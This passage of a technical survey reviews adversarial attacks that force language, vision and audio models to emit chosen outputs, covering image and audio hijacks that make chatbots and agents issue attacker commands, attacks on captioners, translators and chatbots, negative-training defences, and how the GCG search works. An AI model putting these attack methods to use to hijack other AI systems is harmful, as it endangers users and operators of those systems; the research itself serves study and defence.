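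An attack found by searching over tokens may fail when it is entered as text. For example, the search might pick "re" and "boot" as neighbouring tokens. When someone pastes the result into a chat window, the software that splits text into tokens may read "reboot" as one token, so the model receives a different input from the one that worked. *Claudini* tested its attacks on the tokens directly and warns that some may not survive conversion to text and back. Its success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can feed tokens straight into the model. A search can avoid the problem by converting every candidate to text and back, and discarding those that change.

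The same can happen to a target. If the target is the two tokens "re" and "boot" and the model writes "reboot" as one token, the text is correct but fails a token-for-token check. *Claudini* excluded such sequences from its random targets.

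## How well do the attacks work through images and sound?

An attacker can change a picture or a recording in small steps instead of searching through tokens. At each step, the gradient of the loss shows whether to make each pixel brighter or darker, and the attacker often repeats this a thousand times or more. The same method works for sound, where a two-second clip at the common rate of 16,000 samples per second has 32,000 numbers to adjust.

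The changes usually have to be too small for people to notice. Projected gradient descent keeps them small by undoing any part of a step that would change a pixel by more than a fixed limit. Researchers often state the limit in 255ths, because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Instead of a fixed limit, an attack can add a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the changes.

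### Image captioners

Show-and-Fool, the captioning attack by Chen and colleagues, multiplies the loss by a constant c and adds a penalty. They started at c = 1 and raised it tenfold at a time until the attack worked, then tried values in between to find a fainter version. Each try took 1,000 steps, or about 38 seconds per picture. The attack never produced the exact target in 4.2% of cases, but the captions in those cases still shared many words with it.

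Forcing one, two or three keywords into the caption worked for 96% to 97.5% of pictures. Forcing three keywords took more noise on average than forcing a complete caption, probably because the keyword search has no target sentence to guide it.

Chen and colleagues also tested their altered pictures on a second captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell. For one picture of a bathroom, the target was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and the second captioner produced "A man on a surfboard in the air". Because they counted similar captions as successes, this test is not evidence that exact captions transfer.

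### Captions with gaps

Xu and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures, and gave each one five target captions that the captioning model had generated for other photographs. This made 5,000 attacks on each model. They also made partial targets from every complete one, either by leaving one to three words unspecified or by specifying only one to three words.

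Xu and colleagues treat the free words in a target such as "a ___ riding a wave" as latent variables, meaning unknowns that the algorithm has to estimate. This avoids summing over every way of filling the gaps. They tried two methods, both of which alternate between filling the gaps and adjusting the noise.

The first method is a version of expectation maximisation (EM):

1. Going from left to right, the algorithm estimates how likely each word is to fill each gap, given the current altered picture. It might estimate 0.6 for "man", 0.3 for "woman" and 0.1 for "dog".
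2. It keeps only the three likeliest words per gap, so three gaps give 27 captions to consider, however large the vocabulary is.
3. It adjusts the noise to raise the average log-probability of these captions, weighted by the estimates, while keeping the noise small.
4. It returns to step 1, for up to 50 rounds.

If O stands for the dictated words, H for the free words, δ for the noise and q for the estimate from step 1, the method rests on this identity:

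log P(O | δ) = Σ_H q(H) log [P(O, H | δ) / q(H)] + KL(q ‖ P(H | O, δ))

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate is from the true distribution of the free words. It is never negative, so the sum before it can't exceed the log-probability the attacker wants to raise. Step 1 is meant to bring the sum closer to that log-probability, and step 3 raises the sum. However, the estimate for each gap uses only the words before the gap, so it doesn't account for which fillers would lead naturally into the dictated words that follow.

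The second method is a structural support vector machine (SVM), which compares whole captions:

1. The algorithm fills each gap with the single most likely word, such as "man".
2. It has the captioner write the strongest rival caption, with a bonus for every dictated position where the rival has a different word.
3. It adjusts the noise to make the completed target more likely relative to the rival, and repeats.

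The bonus means that the target caption has to score higher than its rivals by a clear margin. Show-and-Fool's margin loss also compares the target with rivals, but it does so one word at a time, always following the target's earlier words. In the SVM method, the rival is a whole caption, and each of its words follows the rival's own earlier words.

These are the shares of targets that each method forced:

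| Target | Show-Attend-and-Tell, EM | Show-Attend-and-Tell, SVM | Show-and-Tell, EM | Show-and-Tell, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3% | 98.1% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| One word free | 91.5% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| Two words free | 75.9% | 84.7% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Three words free | 56.0% | 75.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |
| Only one word dictated | 89.1% | 85.0% | 46.1% | 28.7% |

A third captioner, SCST, gave almost the same results as Show-Attend-and-Tell on complete captions. The SVM method did better than EM on captions with two or three gaps, but it used more noise, so it isn't clear which method is better. When Xu and colleagues multiplied the weight of the noise penalty by 100, EM's success rate on complete captions for Show-Attend-and-Tell fell from 99.3% to 41.3%.

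Xu and colleagues attribute Show-and-Tell's low rates to how it uses the picture. Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST use the picture again for every word, so the noise can influence each word directly. Show-and-Tell receives the picture only at the first step, so any influence on the tenth word has to pass through the nine before it. The captioners also had different image-recognition networks in these runs, so comparing their success rates doesn't isolate this cause. Better evidence is that forcing a word in Show-and-Tell succeeded less often the later the word came in the caption.

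Xu and colleagues compared their methods with Show-and-Fool on one copy of Show-and-Tell, using the same penalty weight throughout. EM forced 71.3% of complete captions, Show-and-Fool's margin loss 65.9%, and the SVM method 50.0%. The comparison is weakened by EM's use of more noise than Show-and-Fool and by the choice of margin κ. Xu and colleagues set κ to 10,000, the default in Show-and-Fool's published code, but the Show-and-Fool paper gives 1 for most experiments. At 10,000 the cap on the loss never takes effect, so the search keeps strengthening target words that already score highest.

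A simpler loss, which only raises the scores of the target words, reached 52.3%. It leaves out the part of the softmax that depends on all the other words. Chen and colleagues had treated that part as a constant, but Xu and colleagues point out that it changes with the noise. Raising a target word's score does not help if the other words' scores rise as much.

Xu and colleagues couldn't force captioners to produce attributive clauses (as in "a man who is riding a wave"), and they take this as a sign that captioners are less flexible than people. But they show only one example of the test, and a failed search doesn't prove that no image would work.

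### Speech recognisers

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser that writes letters instead of words. It divides each second of sound into 50 frames and gives every frame a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank symbol. To get the text, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With "–" as the blank, both "u u – p" and "u – p p" become "up". The probability of a text y is the sum over all the symbol sequences π that reduce to it:

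P(y | x) = Σ_π Π_i P(πᵢ | x)

Here πᵢ is the symbol for frame i. The negative logarithm of this sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. Unlike a captioner or chatbot, DeepSpeech doesn't take its earlier output as input, so a wrong letter doesn't change the probabilities of later ones.

Carlini and Wagner measure distortion by comparing the loudest point of the noise δ with the loudest point of the recording x, in decibels:

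distortion = 20 log₁₀(max |δ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x|)

The attack produced the exact target text every time in a test on 100 recordings, with ten wrong transcriptions tried for each. The distortion averaged −31 dB, which means the peak of the added noise was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's peak. Each extra letter in the target added roughly 0.1 dB.

Switching to a margin loss then reduced the average distortion to −38 dB. (The printed formula swaps the target and the competing output.) These quieter examples were reliable only with greedy decoding. Under beam search, the transcription often came closer to the target but didn't match it.

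Louder noise, at −18 dB, could make DeepSpeech output 50 letters per second, the most it can produce. Five-second clips of classical music needed noise at −20 dB to be transcribed as chosen sentences. Silence was the easiest output to force, requiring noise below −45 dB.

The search still needs many small steps. When Carlini and Wagner took a single large step along the gradient, the loss fell at first but levelled off well before the model produced the target. Their full attack took up to 5,000 steps and about an hour per recording, and the altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker.

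OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, transcribes speech one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tried to make nine versions of Whisper transcribe ordinary speech as a command to open a malicious website. They got the exact command for 76% to 100% of recordings with the English-only versions and 53% to 82% with the multilingual ones. The first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss.

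Each version was tested on only 17 recordings, so one recording changes the success rate by about six percentage points, and the rates show no clear relationship to model size. Olivier and Raj also write that an attack counted as a success only if the noise was at least 30 dB below the speech. The average for the largest version was only 26.6 dB, so its 82% success rate seems to include attacks with noise above that limit.

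In those attacks, every recording needs its own noise. The earlier search for one snippet that forces the same ten-word line after any recording worked only about 2% of the time. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second snippet that, when played before other speech, makes Whisper output nothing. This target is probably much easier because the snippet only has to make Whisper output the end-of-sequence token first. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that a quieter snippet keeps most of the effect on the smaller versions of Whisper. The snippet in *Controlling Whisper* (2024) makes Whisper translate speech when the operator asked for a transcript, so it controls the task but not the exact words.

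### Chatbots that accept pictures

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) attacked LLaVA, an open chatbot that accepts pictures and text. They wanted LLaVA to answer every request with the same sentence, an instruction to download a guide from an attacker's website. So they optimised each picture over 52,000 user instructions and tested it with 1,000 new ones.

When each colour value could change by at most 8/255, LLaVA wrote exactly the target sentence for 99% of the new instructions. The rate was 94% at 4/255 and zero at 2/255. Bailey and colleagues spent at most 12 hours on each picture, so a longer or better search might still succeed at 2/255.

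An attacker who controls only part of the picture can also succeed. A 60-by-60-pixel square, about 7% of the picture, forced the sentence 95% of the time, but a 40-by-40 square never did. If the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture.

Bailey and colleagues also tried to force an email command that contained a copy of the user's message. The image has to make LLaVA write a fixed template and copy new text into it each time. The attack worked 73% of the time at the 8/255 limit, but only 4% with the 60-pixel square.

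The text version of the same task used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that swaps one prompt token at a time. GCG looked for 32 tokens to append to every instruction, and LLaVA replied with the target sentence and nothing else only 13.5% of the time. Most of the replies contained the whole sentence but then continued, so a test that allowed extra text after the sentence would make the gap between pictures and text much smaller.

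More recent open models are vulnerable too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, combined ten pictures, ten target sentences and five user prompts. The attack succeeded 78% to 100% of the time on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL, depending on the model and prompt. GPT-4o judged the outputs instead of a string comparison, so some of the successes may not be exact matches. Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL also have identical rates on four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error.

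Wang and colleagues first tried projected gradient descent on LLaVA, and it failed. They then used Adam, an optimiser that smooths the gradient over many steps, and expressed each pixel as a function whose value always stays within the allowed range. Show-and-Fool had used Adam and a similar function eight years earlier. Bailey and colleagues got projected gradient descent to work on a version of LLaVA, so Wang and colleagues' failure may have come from their settings rather than the method.

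They also offer a proof that a model's output is less stable under changes to a picture than under changes to text. The proof covers only the first output token, and it compares pixel changes with synonym swaps, which are measured in different units, so Bailey and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that pictures are easier to use than text.

Exact outputs matter more when software acts on them. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes altered patches of a screen that make computer-using agents carry out an attacker's chosen actions, across different user requests and screen layouts. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) includes a picture optimised to make a chatbot refuse to help, whatever the user asks.

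### Chatbots that listen

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) made Qwen2-Audio, an open model that accepts sound, write three chosen phrases, including "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". Two- and four-second clips produced the exact phrase in all ten sampled outputs, for every target and both noise limits. The model received no other input. The experiment only checked what the model wrote, so no assistant deleted anything.

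They also made the attack work through a loudspeaker. They played a clip from a laptop, recorded it with a phone and gave the recording to the model. Noise from the basic search never worked, but when they also shifted the clip in time, added random noise and removed bands of frequencies during the search, the recording worked for all ten outputs. Compressing the recording with EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, stopped the attack, although an attacker who expected this could include the compression in the search.

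Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, assume that the attacker can alter a recording but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. They tested their attack, AudioHijack, on 13 models with ten target replies and 100 new user requests for each. On average, the target appeared word for word in 89% to 95% of replies, depending on the type of target. They counted replies that had other text around the target, so their test is looser than Bailey and colleagues'. On three models that can use tools, they also forced commands in JSON, a structured format that software can read, in 85% to 100% of replies.

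Some of these models first convert sound into discrete audio tokens, which block the gradient as words do. AudioHijack runs the model on the real tokens but computes the gradient as if the model had received a weighted blend of them. This worked well on models with more than 16,000 audio tokens, but on SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000, the target appeared in 23% to 57% of replies. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a small set of tokens gives the attacker too few ways to adjust the sound.

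All of these searches need the weights of at least part of a model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) considers an attacker who has only the image encoder, which several systems may share. An attack that forces an exact output on one model rarely does so on a model with different parts. Bailey and colleagues optimised one picture for two models at once, and it forced the sentence 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on a third model.

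AudioHijack transferred to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, which run models closely related to the open ones. One Mistral agent had the same audio encoder as the open version but a larger language model. Recordings that had worked on the open version made this agent refuse ordinary requests in 65% of trials, but give the attacker's web link in only 14%. The link is harder to force because every character must be correct, whereas a refusal can be worded in many ways.

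## What did attacks on translation, summarisation and dialogue models show?

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers could usually force one or two chosen words into a translation or summary, but rarely a whole chosen sentence. The models were small by today's standards, and later attacks on large language models have achieved much more. The early studies are still useful because they show that success rates, including rates of zero, can easily mislead.

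### Keywords in summaries and translations

In Seq2Sick, Cheng and colleagues attacked two recurrent networks (networks that read a text one word at a time). One wrote short summaries of news text and the other translated English into German. Replacing the optimised vectors with real words only at the end had failed, so Seq2Sick returns to real words at every step:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss for all the input words at once.
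2. It shortens each word's change so far by a fixed amount and cancels any change shorter than that. This is the effect of the group lasso penalty, and it returns most words to the original.
3. It moves the vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. It replaces each vector with the vector of the nearest real word. The penalty on distance from real words keeps this jump short.

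The keywords were random words from the output vocabulary, excluding very common ones such as "the". The summariser's inputs averaged 30 to 36 words, depending on the dataset, and the translator's averaged 11.5.

| Goal | Success on summaries | Input words changed | Success on translations | Input words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word in its old position | 84–86% | 2–3 | 89% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | over 99% | about 2 | 100% | 1.8 |
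| Two keywords | 88–97% | 5–6 | 91% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 37–43% | about 9 | 70% | 5.3 |

Forcing a single keyword into the output was easier than forcing an output with no word in its old position, although Cheng and colleagues had expected keywords to be the harder goal. The attack became clearly harder only when it had to force three keywords. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, they claim high success rates "by changing less than 3 words". That is true of single keywords, but forcing three keywords into a translation meant replacing nearly half the sentence.

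It is also unclear from the printed examples how much the attack achieved, because the search put words into the input that were close in meaning to the target output. To get "police arrest" into the summary of an article about food shortages in North Korea, it put "detectives" and "apprehended" into the article. To get the German for "dog sits" into a translation, it put "dog" into the English sentence, and translating "dog" as "Hund" is not a mistake. Cheng and colleagues point out that the inserted words tend to appear alongside the keyword in the training data.

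Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often this happens. They used Seq2Sick to attack an English-to-Chinese translator on 1,418 news sentences, and it forced the keyword into the translation 59% of the time. A check against a bilingual dictionary showed that 44% of these successes had added a translation of the keyword to the English sentence. Discarding those leaves a success rate of about 33%. Even that may be too high, because a dictionary check can miss a related word such as "detectives" for "police". But the remaining successes were not just luck, since replacing 30% of the input at random never produced the keyword.

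Cheng and colleagues offer two pieces of weak evidence that their altered inputs stay close to the originals. A sentiment classifier gave the same label to 97.8% of 500 altered texts, but replacing "korea" with "detectives" can change a text's meaning without changing its sentiment. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. On one dataset, perplexity rose from 102 to 160 with one keyword and to 352 with two.

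Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, changed two parts of the search. They measured how close words were using vectors from a language model instead of the translator's own, because they expected those vectors to capture meaning better. They also recomputed, at every step, where in the translation the keyword would be easiest to insert. The success rate dropped sharply when they fixed that position in advance. When an attack failed, they retried it with a weaker penalty on changes to the input.

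They attacked translators from English into French and German, using 1,000 sentences for each. Some keywords were the second, tenth or hundredth most likely word at some position in the normal translation:

| Keyword | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99% | 87% | 84% | 27% |
| Second most likely word | 76% | 69% | 79% | 69% |
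| Tenth | 81% | 64% | 75% | 62% |
| Hundredth | 86% | 62% | 81% | 63% |

The new attack succeeded more than 75% of the time in every case. But nothing stops its search from adding "war" to the English sentence, so some of these successes may be correct translations too. A success can also be harmless when the target is the second most likely word. In the example Sadrizadeh and colleagues give, the French for a rescue "package" changes from "plan" to "programme", and either word is acceptable.

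Seq2Sick's success rate with a single keyword therefore ranges from 27% to 100% across these studies, depending on the translator and the keyword. The type of network may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues report a success rate 17% lower on a transformer, the design that modern language models use, than on their recurrent translator.

### Changing one word and keeping the rest

A more demanding goal is to replace one word of a translation without changing the others. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried this in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, using translation models that read their input character by character. They were partly motivated by a case in which Facebook translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

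The attack could replace, insert, delete or swap letters, changing up to 20% of the characters in the sentence. It used gradients to rank possible edits and kept the five most promising versions at each step. An edit could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that could change the correct translation, as when the German "nacht" (night) becomes "nackt" (naked). The attack counted as a success only if the new translation overlapped strongly with the old one apart from the chosen word.

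In one example, misspelling the German word for "psychotherapist" made the translation model output "psychopath". The attack was more than ten times less successful when the target was the hundredth most likely word than when it was the second most likely. Sadrizadeh and colleagues saw no such drop, but their attack could place the target word wherever it fitted best and didn't have to preserve the rest of the translation. It also changed the input more when the target word was less likely.

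Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They couldn't compute gradients for these systems, so they trained copies on the services' translations, used the copies to find adversarial inputs, and then tried those inputs on the real services.

One attack was designed to turn a word in the translation into its opposite. The search could not use the target word or its synonyms, which deals with much of the problem that Wu and colleagues later described. The attack worked on 77% to 88% of 200 sentences when run on the copies. Between 12% and 23% of those successes also worked on the real services, or roughly 10% to 19% of all the sentences.

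In their second attack, Wallace and colleagues aimed to make nonsense inputs produce an exact translation. They started with an input that already produced it, such as the English sentence "I will kill you" for its German equivalent, and kept replacing words as long as the translation stayed exactly the same. On the copies, they could alter 88% to 91% of inputs this way, replacing about a third of the tokens on average. Between 11% and 17.5% of these altered inputs also worked on the real services.

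These rates come from ordinary news sentences, not threats. About two thirds of each input remained, so the translation model may often have relied on what was still legible. In the printed example, a garbled bomb threat, a reader can still guess the original. This objection applies less to *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs* (2019), which describes translations that stayed the same after the attack replaced several words, including central ones, with words of very different meaning.

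### Looking for abuse in a friendly chatbot

He and Glass had no working input to start from, and the vectors they found by continuous search stopped working when rounded to real words. Each rounded vector was close to the original, but the differences added up as the encoder processed the sentence.

They therefore wrote a search called gibbs-enum, which uses only real words throughout:

1. Fill the input, of up to 15 words, with random words. If the input has to be fluent, start with a sentence from a language model instead.
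2. At the first position, use the gradient to pick the 100 words that look most likely to lower the loss.
3. Run the chatbot on each of those 100 versions, and keep the best one if it beats the current input.
4. Do the same at every other position, which completes one sweep.
5. Repeat until a sweep brings no improvement, or for at most 50 sweeps.
6. Start again from ten different inputs and keep the best result.

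The gradient describes the effect of a small change to a word's vector, but swapping the word changes the vector a lot. The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then measures the true loss of each. For a 15-word input, it tests at most 750,000 candidates per target, a tiny share of the possible inputs.

He and Glass ran the search on chatbots trained on three collections of conversations: the Ubuntu support chats, Switchboard (transcribed telephone calls) and OpenSubtitles (film dialogue). The first two are mostly friendly, but the film dialogue contains plenty of insults and threats. For each collection they trained a simple model, whose decoder receives only the encoder's final state, and an attention model, whose decoder can look back at every input word.

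The targets came from three lists. The malicious list had 1,000 sentences, made from 200 basic ones by adding openings such as "well" and "oh". The random list had 500 strings of up to eight common words in no sensible order. The normal list had 500 replies the model had produced.

The normal list tests the search, because the Ubuntu replies on it came from greedy decoding, so each is certain to have an input that produces it. If the search had found none of those inputs, its failure on malicious targets would not have been evidence that no input produces them.

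In this table, the first figure in each pair is for the simple model and the second is for the attention model:

| Targets and criterion | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, greedy | 65% / 82.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Normal, minimum | not tested | 99.4% / 100% | 99.4% / 100% |
| Malicious, greedy | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 6.6% |
| Malicious, average | 53.9% / 57.7% | 18.9% / 20.8% | 72.9% / 73.5% |
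| Malicious, minimum | 13.6% / 16.7% | 0% / 0.1% | 29.4% / 29.4% |
| Malicious, average, fluent input | 48.6% / 49.2% | 18.7% / 19.6% | 59.4% / 60.8% |
| Malicious, minimum, fluent input | 9.1% / 10.2% | 0% / 0% | 8.8% / 9.8% |
| Random, any criterion | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Under greedy decoding, the Ubuntu chatbots never produced a malicious target. The search had missed 35% of the normal replies on the simple model, so it could have missed some malicious ones too. If malicious triggers were as easy to find as normal ones, the search would miss three reachable targets in a row only about 4% of the time, so hardly any of the 1,000 malicious targets could be reachable. But malicious triggers may well be harder to find, because many inputs probably produce a bland reply such as "what is the problem", while only a few strange ones might produce a threat.

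The zero result for Switchboard under greedy decoding is weaker evidence. Decoded this way, the chatbot gave very few different replies, mostly variations on "i don't know", so He and Glass had to build its normal list by sampling. The near-perfect scores on that list show that the search works under the sampling criterion, but not how often it would find a trigger under greedy decoding.

The greedy hits on OpenSubtitles included nasty sentences, such as "go to hell" and "i'll kill you", but also mild ones, such as "that's enough", which He and Glass had also listed as malicious. The hit rate therefore depends partly on what they chose to call malicious. Their list also contains near-duplicates, so one weakness can count several times.

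Sampling gave very different results. By the average criterion, more than half of the malicious targets were at least as probable per word as real replies on the Ubuntu models. The rates fell a lot under the minimum criterion, because the nastiest word in the sentence usually stayed improbable. Requiring fluent inputs cost little on Ubuntu but removed about two thirds of the minimum hits on OpenSubtitles. (He and Glass write that the average criterion with fluent inputs gives more than 20% on all three collections, but their own figures for Switchboard are just below that.)

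### Trying every possible input

On one small task, He and Glass could be sure they had missed no inputs. They trained models to read a word letter by letter and write the next word in the text. Six positions with 33 possible symbols each give about 1.3 billion possible inputs, and they ran all of them under greedy decoding.

None of the inputs produced any of 500 malicious strings or 18,000 random ones. Real words written backwards appeared in at most 0.03% of cases. But one model could write only 22% of the 10,000 ordinary words in the vocabulary, and the other only 9%, so even an ordinary word can have no input of the permitted length that produces it. Many of the other outputs were near-words such as "businesse", so the models had not simply memorised a list.

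This is strong evidence about those small models, but weaker evidence about a chatbot with a much larger input space. He and Glass suggest that the decoder resembles a language model and so is unlikely to produce ungrammatical text, which would explain why the attack never forced random strings. Later searches did force random strings from large language models, so the difficulty does not apply to all sequence models.

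### Why a friendly chatbot can threaten someone

The Ubuntu chatbots' training data contained few threats, yet some inputs made threats fairly probable. Copying from the training data doesn't explain most of these results, because over 70% of the malicious targets that met the minimum criterion with a fluent input did not appear in that data, even as part of a longer sentence.

He and Glass attribute this to the training, which taught the model "what to say" but not "what not to say". Ubuntu users often write about killing processes, and sometimes joke that a parent will kill someone for wiping a computer. The model can learn from such sentences that "i will kill you" is good English, but nothing in the training marks it as a bad reply to a customer.

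They also offer an explanation for why Ubuntu had more hits than Switchboard, although the conversations in both collections are friendly. The Ubuntu model's replies depended more on the user's message, which gives an attacker more influence over them. Answering nearly everything with "i don't know" makes a chatbot hard to manipulate but also not very useful.

Two later studies also found it easier to make a chatbot say things it normally says than things an outsider wants it to say. In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to write inputs for a Twitter chatbot, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply resembled the target. In *Chat as Expected*, Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020) trained a new network for each target. This method got the chatbot to use 65% of 200 common words, but only 30% of 50 malicious ones. It also came closer to matching target replies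 that the chatbot had produced itself than ones written by people.

When the target was a whole reply, an output counted as a success in both studies if it was similar enough to the target. Similarity was measured by comparing the average word vector of each sentence. On this measure, "i'm sorry i'm not following you" scores 0.952 out of 1 against the target "i'm not following you", although it would fail if an exact match were required.

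The 2020 study found that longer targets were usually easier to get close to, whereas longer outputs are harder to force exactly. The similarity measure probably explains part of this. Even when Liu and colleagues gave the chatbot the real messages that people had answered, the similarity between its replies and the people's replies averaged 0.44 for the shortest targets and 0.57 for the longest.

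### Teaching the model what not to say

If the trouble is that training never marks a reply as bad, the obvious remedy is to add such training. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, tried this with the inputs that gibbs-enum found. Whenever the search hit a malicious target, they alternated two changes to the model's weights θ until the input no longer counted as a hit:

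θ ← θ − α ∇ log P(malicious target | trigger input)

θ ← θ + αλ ∇ log P(real reply | real message)

The first change makes the malicious reply less likely after that input. The second is ordinary training on a real exchange, to preserve the chatbot's normal behaviour. The constant α sets the step size, and λ sets the weight of the ordinary training. The procedure went through the list of targets 20 times, with a new search for each target every time.

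A model could pass by learning to avoid only the listed sentences. To test for this, He and Glass trained against 500 targets and kept another 500 for testing. They also tried adding 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the training list. These are the hit rates without the fluency requirement:

| Chatbot and criterion | Training targets, before and after | New targets, before and after | New targets, after training with paraphrases |
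|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, minimum | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard, average | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles, minimum | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 6% |

The effect carried over to new sentences, and the paraphrases helped a lot. However, the new sentences closely resembled the old ones. For instance, the training list included "I will kill you" and the test list included "i'm going to kill you". We can therefore infer little from the results about kinds of abuse that the list doesn't cover.

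The training did little harm to the normal behaviour of two of the chatbots. Without paraphrases, perplexity on real conversations rose from 59.5 to 60.4 for Ubuntu and barely changed for Switchboard. For OpenSubtitles it rose from 70.8 to 77.9, but it fell to 68.8 when the training included 500 paraphrases, so the effect on that chatbot is hard to judge.

The method also made the model avoid harmless words such as "you" and "i" in ordinary replies, because they appear in so many insults. He and Glass dealt with this by exempting seven very common tokens, including the one that ends a sentence. They write that the training would ideally lower the probability of only the offensive part of a sentence, but it made almost every word in the malicious sentences less likely.

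They used the same idea against dull replies, by penalising any reply that the chatbot gave too often. On Switchboard, the share of greedy outputs taken up by the most frequent reply fell from 37.4% to 9.8%. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) criticised this use of negative training in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*. They argued that counting repetitions misses generic replies that are rare, and that the penalty can push the model towards rare replies that mean nothing. That criticism applies less to malicious replies, where the training uses a list of bad sentences instead of a count.

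The malicious hit rates have a different weakness, because He and Glass measured them with gibbs-enum, the same search they had used for training. They also ran a smaller search than in their first study, with five sweeps and five starting points. The training may have removed most of the trigger inputs, or left some that gibbs-enum is bad at finding. Repeating the test with normal replies on the retrained chatbots would show whether gibbs-enum still worked, and a stronger search could look for triggers it missed.

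## How are prompts found that make a large language model emit a chosen string?

Tianxing He and James Glass found no inputs that made their Ubuntu chatbots produce threats under greedy decoding. Five years later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which made the open chat model Vicuna output 88 out of 100 harmful strings word for word. Other researchers have since published dozens of variations and alternatives, and in 2026 AI agents began to write better ones.

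### One step of GCG

GCG changes a prompt one token at a time. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, as Llama-2's does, there are about 640,000 possible swaps. Running the model on all of them would reveal the best swap, but it would take far too long. GCG therefore uses the gradient to guess which swaps are worth trying. With Zou and colleagues' settings, one step goes like this:

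1. Run the model on the current prompt and the target, and compute the gradient of the token-forcing loss at every prompt position.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how each possible token at each position would change the loss. Keep the 256 most promising tokens per position, which makes a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.
3. Make 512 copies of the prompt. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
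4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the true loss of each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again.

The estimate in step 2 is cheap. The model represents each token v by a vector e(v). If u is the current token at some position and g is the gradient there, then replacing u with v changes the loss by roughly:

g · (e(v) − e(u))

A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary. However, the estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from one token's vector to the other's, which is often wrong. Like He and Glass's gibbs-enum, GCG therefore computes the true loss before choosing a swap. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute, and leaves the other steps unchanged. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still uses the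 true loss to choose the swap.

Unlike Gibbs-enum, which accepted only improvements, GCG as printed keeps the best of the 512 copies even if the current prompt was better. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, which may help the search escape local minima.

A full run of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidate prompts.

### What came before it

GCG's way of shortlisting tokens comes from *AutoPrompt* (2020), which finds prompts that turn a language model into a classifier. AutoPrompt also uses the gradient to pick promising tokens and then checks them with the model, but it chooses one position before each step and tests swaps only there. It can therefore waste a whole step on a position where no swap helps much. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

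Jones and colleagues had improved on AutoPrompt in another way with ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). ARCA also works on one position at a time. It puts several random tokens in that position, computes the gradient at each, and averages the results, rather than using only the gradient at the current token. An estimate based on one token is less accurate for tokens farther from it, so the average should be more accurate across the vocabulary. ARCA then computes the true score of the highest-ranked tokens and keeps the best one.

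Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The targets were toxic online comments of one to three tokens, and the prompts had two to eight tokens, none of which could appear in the target. For three-token targets, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those targets may have no prompt that works, so the researchers also calculated success rates for only the targets that at least one run of any method had reached. For these targets on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt succeeded 29% of the time. ARCA also did better than AutoPrompt at making GPT-2 write the names of US senators, with a success rate of 72% compared with 58%.

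ARCA can also change the output during the search, so a tester can look for any toxic reply to a harmless prompt without choosing the reply in advance. AutoPrompt never succeeded at that task.

Zou and colleagues did not use ARCA's averaging, although they suggested combining it with their search over all positions.

### The harmful-strings test

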